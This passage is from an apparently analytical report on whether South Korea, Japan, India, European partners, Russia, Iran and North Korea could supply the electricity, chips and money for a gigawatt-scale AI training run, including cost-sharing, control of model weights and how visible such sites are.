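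President Lee Jae Myung attended the project's groundbreaking and promised that the government would "mobilize all its capabilities" to make the country a leader in AI, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). But GS wants to borrow 80% of the first phase's 15 trillion won, and lenders will want a reliable tenant. The Korea Economic Daily reports that Anthropic is close to agreeing to become the main tenant. Neither company has confirmed this.

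If Anthropic takes most of the campus, South Korea will host a foreign developer. To make Donghae a national project, the government would have to sign a lease itself while space remains and then obtain the chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, about 50,000 of them for the government. The full order is a little under half of what a year-long run needs, and most of it is going to companies such as Samsung, Hyundai and Naver. South Korea has some bargaining power because SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the memory that Nvidia depends on.

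### Japan

The 100-day run would add only 3.5% to Japan's average electricity load. It would depend heavily on imported fuel, because fossil fuels generate about two-thirds of the country's electricity and Japan imports nearly all of them.

Generating 10 TWh in gas plants would take about 1.3 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas, or 2% of Japan's yearly imports. Japan could almost certainly buy that much, but it might have to buy when prices are high. The Strait of Hormuz was closed for a long period during the 2026 war. Less than a tenth of Japan's gas had been coming through the strait, but Japan's other suppliers could charge more once other countries needed their cargoes.

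Nuclear power would reduce this exposure. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and had restarted 15 by early 2026. The latest is a 1.36 GW unit at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. If it runs 85% of the time, it generates 10 TWh in a year, as much as the training run would use, but Tokyo has many other uses for that electricity. Each restart needs approval from the regulator and, in practice, from local politicians, which has often taken more than a decade.

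Japan can move only a limited amount of power between its east and west. The grid runs at 50 hertz in the east, including Tokyo, and at 60 hertz in the west. Electricity can pass between them only through converter stations, which could carry 2.1 GW in 2025 and should reach 3 GW around 2028. Most of the restarted reactors are in the west, so a 4.2 GW cluster near Tokyo could get only part of its power from them.

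Japan's planned sites are smaller or less certain than Donghae. SoftBank is developing data centres of about 150 MW at Sakai, near Osaka, and more than 300 MW at Tomakomai, in Hokkaido. Together, the two sites would take about two and a half years to use 10,000 GWh. Developers have proposed a 3.1 GW campus at Nanto, in Toyama prefecture, starting with about 400 MW at the end of 2028. Voltgrid News mentions talks between Anthropic and JERA, Japan's largest power producer, about sites at JERA's power stations, with no agreement signed.

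Japan's government has more money for AI and chips than most governments. In 2024 it announced over ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support through 2030. A site for the year-long run would cost about three quarters of that, but much of the money is for making chips in Japan. Unless priorities change, Japan is more likely to have several sites of a few hundred megawatts by 2029 than one that could host the run.

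### India

India is adding generation faster than any other country in this group. Its total capacity passed 500 GW in 2025, and companies added more than 40 GW of wind and solar that year. Coal plants ran at about two-thirds of their capacity on average, so a good deal of firm generation also sits idle for part of the day.

In India, electricity demand is hardest to meet in the evening, especially during heatwaves. Solar output disappears while air conditioners are still running, and coal plants have to make up the difference. Transmission is behind as well, and solar farms in Rajasthan have at times had to switch off several gigawatts because the lines were not ready. A 100-day run from November to February would avoid the worst of the heat.

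Most power cuts in India happen in local distribution networks, which a gigawatt site would bypass by connecting directly to the high-voltage grid. That grid has been much more stable since 2012, when a failure cut off power to more than 600 million people. Developers would still want more backup power than in France or Japan, which would add to the cost.

Companies have announced several sites in India that would be big enough for such a run. Google plans to invest $15 billion over five years in a campus at Visakhapatnam with an initial capacity of about 1 GW. Reliance is building a site at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, with a reported eventual capacity of 3 GW. At those capacities, Google's site would use 10,000 GWh in about 14 months and Reliance's in less than five. But Reliance expected only about 120 MW to be running by the end of 2026.

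Public funding is India's weakest point. The government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, 2% of the price of a site for the year-long run. It gives researchers and start-ups cheap access to about 38,000 AI chips, many of them rented from private companies. India's economy is large enough to support a $50 billion project, but the taxpayers funding it would be much poorer than Europeans. Like South Korea, India seems likely to host large foreign clusters several years before it could commission a run of its own.

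### Sharing the run

Four European countries could each take a quarter of the 100-day run. Each would need a site with a peak draw of 1.4 GW, the same as Fouju's eventual grid connection and the largest single loss that Nordic grid operators plan for. The costs in the table are based on an equal split of the $180 billion, paid over four years.

| Country | Whole run, share of average load | Quarter of the run, share of average load | Yearly cost of a quarter, share of GDP |
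|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| France | 7.6% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| United Kingdom | 11% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Norway | 27% | 6.6% | 2.2% |

None of these countries could manage the run alone, but sharing it would make it fairly manageable for the three larger ones, and Norway could pay for its part with about 2% of its sovereign wealth fund. Fibre links across Europe would be short enough for training. Adding South Korea or Japan would bring more power and money but would probably require new undersea cables.

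#### Where the chips sit

The cheapest sites are where power is available, mainly in France and the Nordic countries. Mistral has committed €1.2 billion to an AI cluster in Sweden for this reason, according to interface. But governments that pay for a project will usually want it in their own country, and interface finds that political and industrial considerations already affect where European projects go.

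The EU's rules allow a gigafactory to have sites in several countries, as long as one site has at least 75,000 H100-equivalents. Nokia, Telia and three other companies have teamed up to bid for a gigafactory in the Nordic and Baltic region, as Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. Every site must be in an EU member state, so a group that included Norway or the United Kingdom would need a separate agreement.

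#### Who pays

The gigafactory rules offer one model. Member states can combine their contributions, and when a project has one full-size site and some smaller ones, the EU divides its funding by the number of chips at each. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists 18 countries that have signed the joint purchasing agreement.

Dividing the money according to how many chips each country hosts would suit the hosts, but it doesn't settle what a country gets if it pays and hosts none. CERN, the European physics laboratory, charges its members roughly in proportion to national income and gives their scientists access to the same machines. That works for research that everyone publishes. Governments would probably want something more valuable in return for funding an AI model, such as a guaranteed share of the computing needed to run it.

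#### Who controls the model

Agreeing on who controls the model would be the hardest part. With data parallelism, every site would hold a full copy of the weights throughout the run, so each host government could keep the model whatever the agreement said. The partners could reduce this risk by dividing the model's layers between countries so that none had all of them. However, training would probably be slower, and a failure at any site would stop the run.

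The partners would also have to decide in advance who may use the finished model, whether armed forces and intelligence agencies can have it, and who can stop the run if the model shows dangerous abilities. Giving every partner a veto could stall the run over a disagreement, while majority voting would leave some countries paying for a model that others might use in ways they oppose. The EU gives each gigafactory a public governance body that must approve changes of ownership and any major change of purpose. This is a starting point, but the body oversees a data centre rather than a model. The United States would also have informal influence, since the partners would depend on its chips.

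Such negotiations take time. The European Commission proposed the gigafactories in February 2025, and the first ones may open in late 2028. Together, the seven would then have 220,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of what the 100-day run needs.

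## Russia, Iran and North Korea

None of these three countries could carry out a 10,000 GWh run with the chips it is known to have. Russia has enough electricity, but probably only 1–6% of the chips it would need, even if the run lasted a year. Iran is already rationing power, and a year-long run would take about 40% of North Korea's electricity. Sanctions bar all three from legally buying advanced American chips, so these countries are a good test of how far a state can get with electricity alone.

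### Russia's electricity

Russian power stations generated 1,194 TWh in 2025, including 767 TWh from thermal plants, 219 TWh from nuclear and 201 TWh from hydropower, according to TASS's *Power generation in Russia down 1.5% year on year in 2025* (2026). The run would use about three days of that output.

Russia also has far more generating capacity than it uses, even at peak demand. TASS's *Electricity generation in Russia falls by 1.2% in 2025* (2026) puts the main grid's capacity at 271 GW at the start of 2026, and business-magazine.online (2026) puts the year's peak demand at 166 GW. The difference of 105 GW is almost 19 times the 5.6 GW peak of the 100-day run. The usable margin is much smaller, because some plants are old or under repair and the lines between regions can't carry all the surplus to where people need it. Demand peaks in December, so a summer run would be easiest to supply.

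Moscow, where most of the AI companies are, has little spare power. Utilities there are refusing to connect new data centres, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Demand reached a record in 2025 in Moscow and across the southern and far-eastern systems. South-eastern Siberia is also too short of power to supply 4.2 GW for the training run. A ban on cryptocurrency mining in parts of Irkutsk, Buryatia and the Trans-Baikal Territory freed 320 MW, which officials said got the region through its January peaks without cutting supply to other customers (ForkLog's *Mining Ban in Russia Reduces Energy Consumption by 300 MW*).

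The Urals and western Siberia are probably the best places for a large site, because they have gas fields and big power stations. The Surgut-2 gas plant has a capacity of about 5.6 GW, the same as the run's peak, though its current customers would need power from elsewhere.

Cryptocurrency mining shows that Russia can power computing on this scale. Miners use about 16 TWh a year, according to *Russia Crypto Mining Tax Revenues Lag Despite Rising Use* (2026). That is an average of 1.8 GW, well above the 1.14 GW that a year-long run needs. If the government gave all the miners' electricity to the run, the run would receive its 10,000 GWh in seven and a half months.

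The government could not reuse the miners' machines to train a model because they perform only one fixed calculation, and the freed power would be scattered across many sites. Even so, the government is already pushing miners out of crowded grids. In Moscow, the region's energy minister estimated that mining took about 1 GW of the supply (Interfax, 2026), and a mining ban runs from August 2026 until the end of 2032.

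### Russia's chips

Nvidia stopped supplying Russia almost immediately after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and TSMC stopped too. RFE/RL (2025) cites an insider's unconfirmed estimate that Sber, the state-run bank that develops the GigaChat models, had since accumulated about 9,000 AI chips. The internet company Yandex has three large supercomputers with about 3,800 A100s, the generation before the H100.

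| | Chips | Share of a year-long run's 900,000 | Share of a 100-day run's 3.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber, as reported | 9,000 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Yandex's supercomputers | 3,800 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Both together | 12,800 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Generous guess for all of Russia | 50,000 | 5.6% | 1.5% |

The table counts every chip as an H100, which overstates Russia's computing power. The last row allows for unofficial imports, which totaled thousands of servers in 2024. Five thousand servers with eight chips each would add 40,000 chips.

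Electricity figures suggest a similar total. MEXC quotes Sergey Sasim of Russia's Higher School of Economics as saying that Russian data centres draw about 1 GW and that AI uses 4–8% of their computing power. If AI uses the same share of their electricity, it draws 40–80 MW, enough for about 30,000 to 60,000 H100s.

For a year-long run, Russia would therefore need at least 18 times as many chips as it has, and about 70 times as many as Sber and Yandex are known to have had. 50,000 H100s would take about 18 years to use 10,000 GWh.

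The war has probably made the shortage worse. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Yandex and Sber data centres that hold roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that all three Yandex supercomputers went out of service. The buildings use outside air for cooling, so smoke could have reached chips away from the fires. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board. The specialists in the article had not inspected the machines but expected cleaning to take months and replacing damaged chips to take years.

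Replacements are hard to find. bne IntelliNews reports that unofficial imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) also reports a sharp fall. Russia's own Baikal AI chips are not due until about 2029 or 2030.

Russian developers already work around the shortage by starting from Chinese models. Novaya Gazeta Europe found in tests that four of the five main Russian models were built on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex has said that starting from Qwen's weights cuts its training time about tenfold. GigaChat is the exception, though its developers say DeepSeek's V3 inspired it.

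### Russia's budget

All Russian companies together budget $1.5–2.5 billion a year for AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews. At that rate, they would take at least 20 years to spend the $50 billion that a site for the year-long run would cost.

Borrowing in Russia is also expensive. Sber reported in 2026 that the central bank had cut its main interest rate to 15%. At that rate, interest on $50 billion would be $7.5 billion a year, compared with $2.9 billion at the 5.75% that most of Anthropic's protected lenders accepted. Part of the difference reflects Russian inflation, which was 6%. Sber also projected a budget deficit of 1.9% of GDP, which would roughly double if the state paid for the site in a single year.

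Russia could still spend $50 billion over several years if its leaders wanted the run badly enough. They could probably direct state companies to take part, but they would also need engineers, and many have emigrated. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) argues that the concentration of power in a small circle is a cause of Russia's technological stagnation, because entrepreneurs can't protect what they build. This explains Russia's lack of a company like OpenAI better than it explains why the state couldn't carry out a single training run, for which the lack of chips is a bigger obstacle.

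### Iran

Iran generates enough electricity in a year for the run, but it often can't meet demand. *Iran estimates electricity generation volume at local thermal power plants* (Baghishov, 2026) reports that the country's thermal plants generated 25 TWh during the 40 days of war in early 2026. Even under bombardment, they produced the 10 TWh needed for the run every 16 days.

Iran's power shortages began before the war. The Stimson Center describes a record shortfall of 25 GW in 2025, caused by ageing plants, drought, low investment and subsidised prices that encouraged consumption. In June 2026 the Iranian parliament's research centre forecast that the grid could supply at most 68 GW that summer and would fall 13.6 GW short of peak demand, according to Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran’s blackout-prone power grid* (2026). A 4.2 GW cluster would increase that shortfall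 by almost a third.

Iran's power stations have a total capacity of more than 100 GW, but many can't run at full output when needed. The war severely damaged 4.5 GW of plants and hit about 2,000 grid facilities. By the time of Trend's report, workers had restored 2.5 GW of the damaged capacity and most of the grid facilities.

In winter, Iran's power stations run short of fuel. Most of them burn gas, and the country has struggled to restore gas processing after strikes on the South Pars field in March, as The National's *Iran's President works in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed* (2026) reports. On November 22 Iran began rolling cuts of around two hours every two days, or up to two hours a day in some areas (Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network*). Iran could perhaps supply several gigawatts for a few weeks in spring or autumn, but a year-long run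 would face both the summer and winter shortages.

Any large site would also be at risk of attack. In March, President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants if it did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to Fortune (2026). In late November, Iranians still did not know whether new strikes would come in January.

Iran's chip supply looks even worse than Russia's. The United States has embargoed most exports to Iran for decades, and there is no public evidence that the country has even a few thousand advanced AI chips.

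### North Korea

North Korea generated 25.3 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to South Korean government figures in The Korea Times' *N. Korea drums up renewable energy use amid sanctions-caused electricity shortage* (2026). The run would use 40% of that. If it lasted 100 days, it would need 4.2 GW, more than the country's average output of 2.9 GW, so North Korea could not power it even by cutting off every other user.

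The year-long run would use 40% of North Korea's average electricity output. The real share would be higher, because about 18% of the electricity is lost before it reaches users, according to CIA figures cited by the website NK Insider. The country has 8.4 GW of generating capacity, according to the same figures, which is about three times its average output. Most of that capacity cannot supply power reliably because the plants are short of fuel and need repairs.

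North Korea's government has the authority to divert electricity to a training run, but the country has very little to spare. Ishimaru and Kang (2026) report that the government ordered suppliers to concentrate power on the railways in September 2025, when even provincial capitals had electricity for only about three hours a day.

New solar power would barely help. 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) describes a solar station at Haeju with an output of 10 MW in full sun. If it averages 15% of that, North Korea would need about 760 such stations to generate 10 TWh in a year, plus enough storage to run the chips at night. It would also need to obtain the chips, and United Nations sanctions have banned sales of machinery and electronics to North Korea since 2017.

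### Renting abroad or buying from China

Of the three, Russia has the best chance of using computers abroad. A new decree lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services agree, according to the Reuters report *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (AsiaOne, 2026). Kazakhstan is the obvious candidate, since Yandex already has a large business there and the Kazakh president has welcomed more Russian investment.

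Kazakhstan has far too little computing power. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial company, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips each, that is at most 2,400 chips, or 0.4% of the 560,000 chips of that generation that a year-long run needs. The company's owner has also cut his business ties with Russia.

American rules are another barrier. The November 2026 licence rule covers data centres serving Russian, Iranian and North Korean companies as well as Chinese ones. Kazakhstan has joined both an American and a Chinese AI initiative because it needs technology from both countries, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Washington is now signalling that Kazakhstan may have to choose between the two (RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*). Kazakhstan would take a big risk by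 renting a giant cluster to a sanctioned Russian bank.

China could help more, but it is short of chips itself. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, discussed buying advanced Chinese chips in May 2026, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to make 750,000 Ascend 950s, the most likely chip for Sber to buy, in 2026, and that ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth. A year-long run would need more Ascend 950s than Huawei planned to make that year.

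Smaller purchases of Chinese AI chips are possible. The Russian bank VTB began installing some in March 2026, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*. But to supply hundreds of thousands of chips, China would have to hold back its own AI industry and help another country carry out a larger training run than any of China's own.

If Russia rented the computing in China instead, it could not use its own electricity, and China would control the run. The owner of a data centre can switch off the machines, give priority to another customer or copy the weights. Even if the chips were in Russia, a cluster that large would probably depend on Huawei for software, repairs and spare parts. Iran and North Korea would have even less bargaining power, and any company that rented computing to them would risk American sanctions.

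### Why other governments would notice

A multi-gigawatt site is very hard to keep secret. At the density planned for Colossus 3 in Arizona, a campus with a 5.6 GW peak would cover about 700 acres, or nearly 3 square kilometres. Satellites can photograph the rows of outdoor cooling equipment it would need, and infrared cameras can show which buildings are warm.

The power supply would be just as conspicuous, because the site would need either several high-voltage lines and large substations or one of the world's biggest gas plants beside it. In North Korea, where 38 North's analysts can trace the grid connections of individual cities, a new load of this size would stand out immediately.

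The purchases would attract attention too. The 100-day run needs about seven weeks of the world's AI chip production, and few companies make the chips, their memory or the largest power transformers. Other customers would notice longer waits, and lenders and builders would know about the project.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its dataset of about 500 systems, drawn mainly from company announcements and other public records, covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The dataset includes only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. These gaps are a good reason to doubt that any public list of AI data centres is complete, but they are weak evidence that a 4 GW site could escape a government's notice, because governments also have their own satellites and intelligence services.

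Outsiders who saw a site could estimate its power and conclude that it was large enough for the run, but they could not tell by looking whether it was training one model, serving millions of users or running thousands of experiments.

Electricity is a much weaker guide to smaller runs. At Grok 4's efficiency, a 10²⁶ FLOP run lasting 100 days would draw an average of about 26 MW, no more than many ordinary data centres. Such a run would be larger than those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If Sber's reported 9,000 chips were all H100s, they could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in about three months at 35% utilisation. Sber's models are far worse than Kimi K3, which suggests that a shortage of chips is not its only constraint.
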